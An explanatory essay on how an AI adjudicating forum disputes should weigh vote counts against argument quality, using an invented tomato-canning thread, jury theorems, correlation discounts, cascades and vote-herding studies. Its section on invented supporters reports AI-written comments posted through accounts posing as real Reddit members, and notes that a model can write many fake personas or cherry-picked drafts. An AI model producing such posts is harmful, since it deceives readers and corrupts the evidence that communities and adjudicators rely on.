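# How AI assistants should weigh community consensus against argument quality when they judge disputes

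## What an AI has to decide when a community disagrees

Online communities argue about facts, tastes and rules, and someone usually has to state the outcome. On Wikipedia, a volunteer editor called the closer reads a finished discussion and does this. On the social network X, contributors to the Community Notes programme write and rate short corrections to misleading posts. AI systems have begun to share this kind of work by summarising long threads, helping moderators and drafting fact-checking notes. X's chatbot Grok also gives public verdicts when users ask for them.

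An AI can report a dispute by setting out what each side holds, or go further and adjudicate it by deciding which side is right or should prevail. The two are hard to separate in practice. A summary that opens with "most members agree" and gives the dissenters half a line at the end will lead many readers to conclude that the majority is right, even if that wasn't the intent.

An adjudicator can consider how many people are on each side and what reasons they give. Often both favor the same side, so it doesn't matter which the adjudicator relies on. The decision is harder when the minority has the better argument, or seems to.

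### A thread about canning tomatoes

In an invented example, a member of a food-preservation forum asks about an old recipe for canning tomatoes without added acid. Fourteen posters say the recipe is safe, because they have always used it. Two say it is unsafe, and one of them cites tested acidity limits.

The two are right. The danger is botulism, a paralysing and sometimes fatal illness. According to the National Center for Home Food Preservation's *Acidifying Tomatoes When Canning*, the bacteria that cause it can grow and produce toxin in a sealed jar of moist food at room temperature if the pH is above 4.6 (a higher pH means less acid). Tomatoes can reach a pH of at least 4.8. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) therefore recommends adding a small amount of acid, which lets home canners treat tomatoes as an acid food.

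A pressure canner, which heats jars above the boiling point of water, does not solve the problem. The USDA's pressure times for plain tomatoes give only as much heat treatment as its boiling-water times, and nobody has properly researched a pressure process for low-acid tomatoes without added acid. UC ANR (2025), the University of California's farm and food advice service, therefore tells home canners to acidify tomatoes whichever method they use. It makes an exception for certain recipes, such as spaghetti sauce with meat, that were designed as low-acid products with longer pressure times.

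The age of the recipe matters too. The USDA no longer counts tomatoes as acid foods, a change that the National Agricultural Library's *Noteworthy Changes to USDA Guidelines* lists among the important revisions since the Second World War. So the fourteen may well have learned from a book that matched the advice at the time.

The official sources support the claim that nobody can rely on this recipe, but not the stronger claim that it will make people ill. Plenty of unacidified jars will happen to fall on the safe side of pH 4.6, so fourteen honest people can all report good results and still be wrong about safety. *Foodborne Botulism Outbreaks in the United States, 2001–2017* (Lúquez, Edwards and colleagues, 2021) counted 326 laboratory-confirmed cases over those seventeen years, of which 94 came from home-canned food of every kind, or between five and six a year in the whole country. The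 illness is so rare that nearly everyone who uses a risky method will have no cases to report.

The fourteen clean records prove little about whether the recipe is safe. Suppose it gave a household a 1 in 1,000 chance of botulism over a lifetime of canning. The chance that all fourteen households would avoid it is 0.999<sup>14</sup>, or about 98.6%, compared with 100% if the recipe were perfectly safe. Fourteen good reports are therefore almost as likely with the risky recipe as with a safe one. The posters couldn't have learned much by inspecting their jars either, since nobody can see, smell or taste the toxin. The US CDC's guide *Home-Canned Foods* warns against recipes that depart from the USDA's, even when they come from a trusted friend or relative.

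### Three questions about one thread

An AI system can meet three different questions about this thread, and users seldom make clear which one they are asking.

One is the factual question of whether this way of canning tomatoes is safe. The answer depends on facts such as the tomatoes' pH, not on how many forum members support the method. The number of supporters is still evidence, because people who have done something for years often know something about it. But an adjudicator has to assess it like any other evidence, and here it is weak.

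Another question is what the participants think. The count settles this for those who posted, fourteen to two, though members who read the thread without posting may think differently. A faithful report has to say that most posters defend the recipe, even though they are mistaken.

The question of rules can be about what the community's rules require or what they should be. If the forum already has a rule that recipes must follow tested guidance, the recipe breaks it even if fourteen people like it. Whether the forum should have such a rule, or should allow untested recipes with a warning label, is much more for the members to decide. A vote may not settle that, since the site's owner also has a say and so, arguably, do readers who will cook from the forum without joining it.

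An AI assistant can mislead people by reporting a community's opinion when they asked for advice. A cook who asks "Can I use this?" will read "Most members consider the recipe safe" as advice, even if it is only an accurate report of opinion. A better reply would begin with the tested limit, then mention that most posters disagree with it because they have long used the recipe without illness.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, makes a related division by subject. On factual questions, the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On personal taste, it should chat and respect the user's preference. On moral questions, it should generally give context without taking a stance, but it should plainly condemn fundamental human rights violations such as slavery. This division helps if the canning thread drifts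 into whether lemon juice spoils the flavour, which has no right answer for the assistant to find. But a single subject can raise all three of the questions above, and the assistant still has to work out which one the user wants answered.

### Majority, consensus and expert agreement

People use "consensus" for several things that carry different weight. A bare majority is anything over half, such as nine of sixteen posters. Community consensus is broad agreement among a community's participants, and fourteen of sixteen looks like it, at least among those who spoke up. Neither term implies that anyone has dealt with the objections.

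The term "rough consensus" comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet and prides itself on not voting. Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that a working group has rough consensus once it has truly considered each technical objection and either accommodated it or given a reasoned answer, even if the objector remains unhappy. A head count may give the chair a good guess at whether the group has reached rough consensus, but it cannot establish that it has.

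Two of Resnick's cases show how far rough consensus can depart from counting votes. In one, a hundred participants declare a protocol ready, while a few object that it will congest the network and has no mechanism for backing off. Nobody has answered the objection, so there is no rough consensus. In the other, about half a dozen active experts have discussed a proposal and answered one member's objection to it. The objector then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues from the same company, to post in support of the objection. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. Resnick argues that the chair may still find rough consensus for the original plan, with five people for it and a hundred against. He concedes that this is the most controversial part of his account.

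By this standard, the canning thread has a large majority but no rough consensus, because "We have always used it" does not address the claim that some tomatoes are above pH 4.6. If the fourteen produced proper tests showing that the recipe reliably keeps jars below that limit, two people who kept objecting could not block agreement forever.

Rough consensus is an attractive standard, but it depends heavily on the chair having enough technical judgment to tell an answered objection from an ignored one. An AI adjudicator would have to make that judgment itself. IETF participants can at least appeal a chair's decision. Resnick was describing principles that he thought the IETF was losing sight of, as chairs increasingly treated informal polls as votes. A group can also consider an objection carefully and still reject it wrongly, so rough consensus does not guarantee truth.

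Expert consensus is agreement among people with the relevant knowledge, possibly none of whom has visited the forum. On the factual question it usually deserves far more weight than agreement among hobbyists, though it too is evidence and can be mistaken. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, says Claude should match its confidence to the evidence even where that puts it at odds with official bodies, and should disagree with experts when it has good reason. The canning thread provides no such reason, because the fourteen offer nothing that bears on measured acidity.

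Anthropic also asks Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. A split on a forum doesn't by itself show that such consensus is lacking. For example, disagreement among home canners about botulism doesn't make the microbiology uncertain.

### What makes an argument good

For judging disputes, the relevant sense of argument quality is how well the reasons and evidence support the conclusion, regardless of who offers them or how many people repeat them. Researchers who study arguments often use a wider notion. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) follow earlier theorists in separating three dimensions. Logical quality depends on whether the premises deserve acceptance, are relevant to the conclusion and are enough to justify it. Rhetorical quality is the power to persuade an audience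 through credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, suitable tone and good organization. Dialectical quality is how much the argument helps resolve the disagreement, including by rebutting counterarguments.

The logical dimension of argument quality matters most for deciding who is right. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) describes its three parts in plain words: the reasons could be true, they tell a reader why one could accept the conclusion, and no further reason is necessary to reach it. "I have always used this recipe" meets the first test, since the posters are probably telling the truth, and it has some relevance. It fails on sufficiency, because almost everyone would have a clean record whether or not the recipe was reliable. The argument from tested limits passes all three tests if its conclusion is only that the recipe is unreliable. The same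 evidence would not be enough to show that every jar on the member's shelf was poisonous.

An AI should also consider how well each side answers counterarguments. The side that cites acidity can explain why fourteen people have come to no harm. Only some tomatoes exceed the limit, and botulism is rare. The other side, which relies on long use, has no comparable explanation for the acidity measurements.

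An AI assistant should not treat persuasiveness as a measure of argument quality. Fourteen warm stories about a grandmother's kitchen may well have more credibility and emotional appeal than a bare pH figure, but that would not make them better evidence. Popularity can influence the judgment less obviously. Ocampo and colleagues list the audience's acceptance of an argument as one part of dialectical quality. A system that scored the thread on that basis could rate the fourteen stories higher because the forum agreed with them, and would then be measuring consensus while appearing to assess the arguments.

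Existing guidance differs in how clearly it ranks consensus against argument quality. Wikipedia's consensus policy tells editors to give more weight to the quality of an argument than to how many people hold it, and usually to give no weight to bare statements of liking or disliking. OpenAI's 2025 text asks the assistant to divide its attention among views in proportion to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". This works when the better-supported view is also the more widely accepted one. The text gives no formula for a thread in which fourteen people accept one view and the evidence favours the other, although "acceptance" could reasonably mean acceptance well beyond a single forum. OpenAI has since revised the document, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that, among other changes, clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

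### Two errors, and who bears the cost

An AI judging a dispute can make two opposite errors. It can miss a correct minority, which is a case where the less popular answer is right, or it can commit a wrongful overturn by rejecting a majority view that was right. Either error is easy to eliminate alone. An AI that always sided with the majority would never commit a wrongful overturn but would miss every correct minority, and one that always sided with the dissenters would do the reverse.

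If the assistant ignores the correct minority in the canning thread, it tells the member that the recipe is fine. The poster who cited the limits loses the argument and may not try again. The greater harm falls on whoever eats the tomatoes, and those people may never have seen the forum. Lúquez and colleagues describe a 2015 church potluck in Ohio after which 29 of the 77 people who ate the food had signs or symptoms of botulism, and one died. Investigators traced the outbreak to a salad made with potatoes home-canned in a boiling-water canner, which does not get hot enough to destroy the bacterium's spores. Potatoes are a low-acid food, so the outbreak is weak evidence about the size of the risk from tomatoes, but it did harm guests who had no part in choosing the canning method. Across all the confirmed cases from 2001 to 2017, about 5% of patients died.

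An AI could wrongly overturn a consensus if the positions in the thread were reversed. In this version, fourteen posters say to add lemon juice, as the tested recipes direct. Two call this superstition, and one of them posts a page of pH readings from a single garden. The readings may be accurate, but they don't show how acidic other people's tomatoes are. An AI that mistook the detail for a strong argument would side with the two, and the people eating the tomatoes would face the same danger as before. The AI would also have publicly overruled sound advice, and the forum's moderators would have to repair the damage. Anthropic points out that a model talks with many people at once, so its errors can repeat across conversations. A model with this weakness may mislead every user who brings it a similar dispute, whereas a mistaken poster misleads only one thread.

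An AI can wrongly overturn a consensus without putting anyone in danger. Suppose the majority correctly defends a properly acidified recipe and the AI sides with two people who think it deadly. The member throws away some good jars and may take the next warning less seriously. How bad an error is depends on what people do as a result, and the popularity of the rejected view is a poor guide to that. In the original thread, the precaution is a little lemon juice or citric acid per jar and the possible harm is paralysis or death, so an assistant could sensibly recommend the acid while still unsure who was right. The ease of the precaution is a reason to recommend it, but it doesn't make the two posters' claim any more likely to be true.

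## What the number of supporters says about the truth

When fourteen people in a thread say one thing and two say the opposite, the count is evidence about who is right. Its strength depends on how often people like these are right and how independently they formed their opinions. In the example worked out below, even moderate dependence between their opinions cuts the odds in favour of the fourteen from about 130 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1.

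### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters are independent, meaning that one voter being right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (taking odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

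For n voters, the chance of a correct majority is the sum, over every whole number k greater than n/2, of

[n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n − k</sup>

Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. With 11 such voters that probability is about 0.75, and with 101 it is about 0.98.

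The result reverses if each voter is right less than half the time, so larger groups are more likely to be wrong. At 40% accuracy, the majority is right with a probability of about 0.25 in a group of 11 and about 0.02 in a group of 101.

This can happen to sensible people. The Stanford entry points out that someone who is right on most questions can still do worse than chance on a particular kind, such as court cases in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying. An adjudicator usually doesn't know in advance whether a dispute is misleading in this way.

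### Turning votes into odds

Condorcet's theorem gives the chance, before anyone votes, that the majority will be right. An AI reading a finished thread already knows how the votes split, so it needs the chance that the larger side is right given that split. List (2004) derives this from the same assumptions in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*. If each voter has a chance p of being right, each vote for a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by p/(1 − p), and each vote against divides them by the same amount. Opposing votes cancel, so only the margin between the two sides matters.

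At 60% accuracy, p/(1 − p) is 1.5. A 14 to 2 split has a margin of 12, which multiplies the odds by 1.5<sup>12</sup>, or about 130. If the adjudicator started at even odds, the odds are now about 130 to 1 in favour of the majority. If the majority's claim seemed far-fetched, with a starting probability of 1 in 100, the same vote raises that probability to only about 57%. List's formula includes the starting probability, which Condorcet's version left out.

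The answer depends heavily on p. The same split gives odds of about 11 to 1 if the posters are right 55% of the time, and about 26,000 to 1 if they are right 70% of the time. Nobody can measure the accuracy of sixteen strangers on a new question that precisely, so an exact figure deserves little trust.

The focus on margins also has the odd consequence that a nearly even split can count as stronger evidence than a unanimous vote. List compares a unanimous jury of twelve with a jury of a thousand that splits 507 to 493. The larger jury has the larger margin, 14 against 12. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the formula gives 292 to 1 for the thousand and 130 to 1 for the twelve.

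Most people would find this hard to believe, with good reason. A thousand independent voters who were each right 60% of the time would almost never split so evenly. The split suggests that they were close to guessing, and if their accuracy was 50.7%, a margin of 14 gives odds of only about 1.5 to 1 that the majority is right. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson drop the assumption that accuracy is known and estimate it from the vote itself, so the size of the jury matters as well as the margin.

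The same check applies to the 14 to 2 split. Sixteen independent posters who are each 60% accurate would split at least that unevenly less than 2% of the time. So either these posters are much more accurate than 60%, which would make their verdict very strong, or they are not independent, which could make it weak, and the count alone can't show which.

List's result also needs voters to be equally good at recognising both answers, and they often aren't. Suppose people call a practice safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 90% of the time when it is dangerous, because harm is rare and nearly everyone has a clean record, as in the canning thread. Each "safe" vote multiplies the odds of safety by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Each "unsafe" vote halves them, since people say "unsafe" 5% of the time about a safe practice and 10% of the time about a dangerous one. If the odds start even, fourteen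 votes for safety and two against make them about 1.9 to 1 that the practice is dangerous. The two votes outweigh the fourteen because each carries more information, even though nobody has looked at the minority's argument.

### Discounting for shared opinions

If fourteen people all read the same web page, their agreement tells an adjudicator little more than the page does. The effective number of opinions puts a figure on this. It is the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information as the correlated ones actually given:

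effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two people's answers, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies the formula to teams of AI models and traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey samples. The formula follows from how much an average varies by chance. Averaging n independent answers divides the variance of a single answer by n. If the answers are correlated, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, so the n answers are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones.

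With r = 0.3, sixteen posters count as 16/5.5, or about 2.9, independent posters. Dividing the margin of 12 by 5.5 as well gives about 2.2. The odds in favour of the majority are then 1.5<sup>2.2</sup>, or about 2.4 to 1, down from 130 to 1. The table shows other values of r, assuming that each poster is right 60% of the time.

| Correlation r | Sixteen posters count as | Odds from a 14 to 2 split | Most that any number of posters can count as |
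|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 130 to 1 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 7.0 to 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 to 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 to 1 | 2 |

The last column is 1/r. At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand posters provide barely more information than sixteen posters with the same correlation. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) similarly concluded that numerical estimates with correlated errors together carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

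Scaling down the margin is an approximation, because Kish's formula matches the variance of an average and doesn't give the probability of a particular split. That probability depends on how the opinions came to be correlated. In one common model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates the leader's influence into a correlation coefficient, so results from one kind of model apply to the other. In the simplest case, the leader is as accurate as everyone else, and the correlation between two followers is the square of the probability of copying. A correlation of 0.3 then means that each poster copies the leader about 55% of the time. Working out the 14 to 2 split exactly in this model gives odds of about 3.4 to 1. Scaling down the margin gives 2.4 to 1, which is some way off, but both figures are far below 130 to 1.

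The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. An AI can't read the actual correlation off a thread, but it can look for signs of it. Posters citing the same page or repeating the same phrase suggest a higher correlation, and posters describing experiences they had separately suggest a lower one.

An adjudicator who applies a large discount for correlation can also dismiss a majority that is right. People who discuss a question share their sources, which makes their opinions more alike but can also make each opinion better. The Stanford entry suggests that discussion usually improves judgment, though it sometimes spreads misleading evidence. If discussion raised each poster's accuracy from 60% to 75% and left the correlation at 0.3, the 14 to 2 split would give odds of about 11 to 1. So an AI shouldn't dismiss a majority just because its members have talked to each other.

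### How posters come to agree

Posters who never speak to one another can still have correlated opinions. A shared textbook or a widely repeated news story will push them all the same way, and secret voting doesn't remove that influence. The Stanford entry describes a case in which the shared evidence points towards the truth 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. If people's judgments are otherwise independent, a larger crowd is more likely to favour whatever the evidence favours, so its chance of being right approaches 80% but never exceeds it.

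For the same reason, agreement between people with different sources and ways of thinking is stronger evidence. Bridging systems such as Community Notes use a related idea by checking for approval from people who usually disagree.

People who post also read each other's posts. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, showed how this can stop a crowd from learning even when everyone in it behaves sensibly. An informational cascade occurs when a person who has seen what others did is better off following them, whatever his or her own information suggests.

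A small example produces the familiar split, here fourteen to two. Each of sixteen posters has a private hint that is right 60% of the time. They post in turn, giving only a verdict, and anyone who finds the evidence balanced follows their own hint. The first poster says "safe" and the second "unsafe". The third and fourth divide the same way, so the first four hints cancel out. Then the fifth and sixth both say "safe". Even if the seventh's hint points to "unsafe", it is one hint against two, so the seventh says "safe" too. The eighth knows that the seventh would have said "safe" with either hint, and so learns nothing from that verdict. This leaves the eighth and everyone after in the same position as the seventh, and they all say "safe".

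The thread ends 14 to 2, but only the first six posts reveal anyone's private information, and the last ten add no evidence. Four of the six cancel out. The remaining two are hints that each multiply the odds by 1.5, so together they give odds of 1.5<sup>2</sup>, or 2.25 to 1, in favor of the majority's view.

Cascades are also fragile, which Bikhchandani and colleagues proposed as an explanation for sudden changes in mass behaviour. Suppose someone posts an "unsafe" result from a test that is right 90% of the time. That is evidence of 9 to 1, enough to outweigh the whole thread and leave odds of 4 to 1 for "unsafe". An AI that treated the fourteen people as independent would weigh the test against odds of 130 to 1 for "safe" and wrongly conclude "safe".

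Real threads have an advantage over this model because people can explain their opinions. A poster who writes "my own jar tested badly, but I'll go with the rest of you" reveals information that a bare verdict would have hidden. In the pure model that information stays hidden, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), describes cascades as blocking learning completely.

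### Early votes and later ones

The score that many sites show next to each comment may not be a reliable poll, because early votes can sway later ones. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested how strong this effect is in *Social influence bias* (*Science*, 2013). They assigned the early votes at random, because a comment that attracts early approval and then more approval may just be good.

The researchers worked with a news-sharing site similar to Reddit, which they did not name. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months from December 2010. Of these, 4,049 received one fake up-vote as soon as they appeared, 1,942 received one fake down-vote, and the remaining 95,290 served as a comparison. Users then cast 308,515 ratings.

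Comments that received a fake up-vote were 32% more likely than untouched comments to get an up-vote from the next voter, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. Fake down-votes drew some further down-votes, but other users corrected them with up-votes, and the final scores were about the same as those of untouched comments.

At least part of the fake up-vote's effect was a change of opinion, because the share of up-votes changed within groups of the same users. Taylor (2013), one of the researchers, says in the summary *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that they found little sign that the fake up-vote had attracted a different set of voters. MIT News reports herding on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT, general news or fun.

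A second experiment had only partly similar results. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) randomly up-voted or down-voted posts and comments on Reddit. An up-vote raised a post's final score by about 11% on average, but it did not raise the average score of comments. A down-vote lowered the scores of posts by about 5% and comments by about 37%, with no sign of the correction that Muchnik and colleagues had seen.

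The two studies may disagree partly because Reddit moves high-scoring items up the page, where more people see them, or because Glenski and Weninger delayed some of their votes by up to an hour. It seems safe to conclude that one arbitrary vote can shift a score noticeably, but the direction and size of the shift depend on the site. Neither study tested whether the comments were true. An AI can infer from them that a score of 400 does not represent 400 separate judgments, but it can't infer a value for r.

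### Missing dissenters and invented supporters

The count in a thread covers only the people who posted. A thread might have 56 readers who are evenly split between two answers. If half of one side posts but only one in fourteen of the other side does, the thread will show 14 to 2. People may stay quiet because they expect hostility, or because someone has already made their point.

It is less clear to what extent hostility silences people. A study covered by PsyPost compared Reddit users who lost equal amounts of karma, their running total of votes, but some losses were easier to notice than others. For example, a fall from 101 to 99 changes the first digit, while a fall from 102 to 100 does not. Users with the more noticeable loss were more likely to post again, which is evidence against the simple claim that down-votes drive people away. But these users may not have repeated the unpopular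 opinion, and the comparison leaves out people who never posted in the thread, because they had no karma to lose there.

A count can also include supporters who don't exist. If one person runs ten of the fourteen accounts and sincerely holds the view, the real split is five to two, and at 60% accuracy the odds fall from 130 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. If the person is paid to promote the view, those ten posts are no evidence, so the split is four to two and the odds are 2.25 to 1. In Resnick's standards example, the hundred colleagues the objector recruited were real people, but they added about as little because they brought no new information.

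Glenski and Weninger's experiment shows that fake votes were once easy to cast on Reddit. Their program voted on more than 60,000 posts over several months, and they checked that the site had neither blocked it nor ignored its votes. But they chose posts at random, and someone who kept promoting one opinion would have looked more like ordinary vote spam. Reddit may also have changed its defences in the more than ten years since.

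Language models also make it easier to write the comments for a fake majority. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a debate forum on Reddit, disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had spent months posting AI-written comments there through accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary members. The researchers were studying persuasion, but someone could use the same method to fill a thread with people who seem to agree.

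Varied wording used to be a modest sign that posts came from different people. A model can now write fourteen personal stories in fourteen styles, so an adjudicator can rely on it much less. Several AI accounts may not represent several opinions even when nobody is scripting them, because copies of one model tend to make the same errors. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that thirty copies debating hard multiple-choice questions produced no more variety of answers than one copy.

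An AI that sees only the text of a thread often can't tell whether its posters are real. The platform may have more evidence, such as account ages, posting times and shared network addresses. Without such data, it is safer to give more weight to details that someone could check, such as a named source or a repeatable test, and less to the number of accounts. But suspecting that some supporters are fake isn't evidence for the other side, because a claim can be true even if some of its supporters are fake.

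### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that can recover a correct minority answer without judging any arguments. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city. Some know the capital is Harrisburg and expect most others to get it wrong.

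Suppose 60% of people say Philadelphia is the capital, which it isn't, and 90% would say so if it were. Everyone knows both percentages but not which case is real, and starts out thinking the two cases are equally likely. Most people say yes in either case, so the majority's answer can't show which case is real.

People's predictions of the vote can help identify the correct answer. A person inclined to say yes takes that as evidence for the case in which 90% say yes, gives that case a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, and so forecasts a yes vote of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%. A person who knows about Harrisburg, or has some other reason to say no, gives the 90% case a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, and forecasts a yes vote of 66%. In the real case, 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, so the average forecast of the yes vote is about 73%. The correct answer, "no", is surprisingly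 popular because it gets 40% of the vote against an expected 27%.

If Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, the average forecast would be about 77% yes and the actual vote 90% yes, so the rule would pick yes because the vote exceeds the forecast. It can side with a majority as well as a minority. When Prelec and colleagues asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, more people said yes than the group had predicted, so the rule picked the majority's answer, which was correct.

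The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of artworks. The gain ranged from 48% fewer errors on state capitals to 14% fewer on general knowledge.

The artworks show how the rule handles shared information. Professionals know that most art sells cheaply, so each tends to guess a low price for an unfamiliar piece. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The vote counted the same background knowledge once for every voter. The predictions also include that knowledge, so comparing votes with predictions removes much of the repetition.

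The rule requires posters' predictions of the vote, which nobody asks for in an ordinary thread. Predictions made after reading the replies would mostly repeat the visible count. A dissenter who writes "I know I'll be in the minority here" partly predicts the vote, but cranks write that too, and most posters give no forecast at all. An AI could invent forecasts for the posters, but these would reflect the model's idea of the group rather than what its members privately know about one another.

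The method has limits even with real predictions. If the group's evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it can still be wrong. People with no idea what others think may guess a 50:50 split, and the economist Aurélien Baillon told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that the rule then just returns the majority's answer. Someone could also promote an answer by dishonestly predicting that few will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions.

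A forum that wanted to use the rule could hide the replies from each member until they had answered and made a forecast. Hiding the replies would also keep the first few posts from swaying the rest, which would make the plain count better evidence.

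## When an argument should outweigh the count

A vote in a thread is indirect evidence. People choose an answer because of something they have read, tried or worked out, and their agreement helps an adjudicator only to the extent that those reasons point towards the truth. If they have also posted their reasons, an adjudicator who can check them may not need the votes. Some writers on rationality sum this up as "argument screens off authority", meaning that who believes a claim, or how many people do, matters much less to someone who can check the case for it.

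### How reasons replace votes

"Screening off" is a term from probability theory. One fact screens off another if anyone who knows the first can learn nothing more about the question from the second. For example, fourteen people look at a thermometer and say that a child has a fever. Their word is good evidence to a parent in the next room. But a parent who has read the thermometer learns nothing further from the fourteen, because all they know came from the same reading:

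P(fever | reading and reports) = P(fever | reading)

The reverse isn't true. A parent who has heard only "fever" can still learn from the thermometer how high it is.

In a thread, people build arguments from evidence about the facts and form opinions based on those arguments. If the facts influence opinions only in this way, an adjudicator who has all the arguments can ignore how many people hold each opinion. Real threads differ from this model in ways that make the count somewhat useful.

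Posters often know more than they write. One of the fourteen may have felt the child's forehead as well as reading the thermometer, and a cook who has ruined several batches may post only "don't do this". Such votes reflect evidence that isn't in any posted argument. But the majority in the canning thread gave their reason, long use without illness, so an adjudicator who has weighed it can learn little more from their votes.

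The posted arguments may also be a poor sample of those that exist. People post what favours their side, and a strong argument may go unanswered because nobody who knew the answer saw it. Experts are more likely to have seen the counterevidence, so their agreement keeps some value even for a reader who has followed every step of the argument. An AI that can search should look for the best published reply before it decides how strong an argument is.

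How much weight an argument deserves also depends on how reliably the AI can check it. Suppose the minority posts a derivation that is sound if they are right and flawed if they are wrong, so that a perfect reader could settle the dispute from it alone. If the AI accepts 90% of sound derivations and 10% of flawed ones, its accepting this one multiplies the odds for the minority by only 9 (0.9/0.1). If the count put the odds at 130 to 1 in the majority's favour, they are still about 14 to 1 in its favour. To overturn that count while still accepting 90% of sound derivations, the AI would have to accept fewer than 0.7% of flawed ones.

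An AI can do some checks reliably, such as redoing a sum or opening a cited page to see whether the quoted figure is there. It is much harder for it to judge whether a study's sample resembles the cases in dispute, and experienced people in the field may see a problem that they can't easily put into words. So the AI should give the count much less weight when it can verify each step of the argument, and more when the argument depends on judgment. The measured error rates of AI judges affect how often they can claim to have verified a step.

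### What an argument is worth in votes

An argument can change the odds that the minority is right, just as votes do. It multiplies them by the chance that someone would produce an argument this good if the minority were right, divided by the chance that someone would produce it if the minority were wrong. If those chances are 50% and 5%, the argument multiplies the odds by ten.

The table applies arguments of different strengths to the 14 to 2 split. The count favors the majority by 130 to 1 if the sixteen posters are independent and each right 60% of the time, and by about 2.4 to 1 if their opinions have a correlation of 0.3. The second column gives the number of independent votes, each also 60% accurate, that would equal each argument in strength.

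| Argument's factor | Worth in votes | If the count gives 2.4 to 1 | If the count gives 130 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 to 1 for the majority | 65 to 1 for the majority |
| 10 | 5.7 | 4.2 to 1 for the minority | 13 to 1 for the majority |
| 100 | 11.4 | 42 to 1 for the minority | 1.3 to 1 for the majority |

An argument that favors the minority by 10 to 1 should therefore reverse the verdict in one case but not the other, even though the thread looks the same in both. An AI needs to estimate how independent the posters are as carefully as it assesses the argument. At a correlation of 0.1, the count favors the majority by 7 to 1, so the same argument puts the minority ahead by only 1.4 to 1, which is hardly enough to decide the dispute.

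The factor of ten is also easy to overestimate, because it depends on how hard people looked for an argument. The 5% above was the chance that one attempt would produce something this good for a false claim. If twenty people make independent attempts and post only the best result, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. For a true claim it is close to 100%. The factor for the same argument therefore drops from 10 to about 1.6, and even the count worth 2.4 to 1 now outweighs it. Anyone with a language model can ask for twenty drafts, though they won't be fully independent, and post the best one without mentioning the rest.

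### Arguments that would convince anyway

The extreme case is a reader who finds false arguments as convincing as true ones. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes how this happened to him with fringe books about ancient history. Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* seemed obviously correct to him, then so did the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. The cycle ended when he read other fringe authors whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another, so at least some had to be wrong. He concluded that his feeling of conviction was worthless in this field and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believed.

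A convincing argument about the Bronze Age multiplied his odds by 1, so he was right not to change his opinion. He applies this only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other fields. He thinks people who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to end up as terrorists or homeopaths, but that if everybody refused to listen, nobody would discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

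An AI adjudicator could adopt the same policy field by field. It has an advantage over Alexander because its developers can show it skilled arguments for claims known to be false and record how often it accepts them. If it accepts them nearly as often as it accepts good arguments for true claims, it should stay with the best available consensus in that field, even when a dissenter's argument seems persuasive.

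### Counting the same reasons twice

An assistant can multiply the weight of the votes by the weight of an argument only if the two are separate evidence, and that depends largely on which came first. Votes cast before anyone posted the argument can't reflect it, but people who read it before voting may have relied on it almost entirely.

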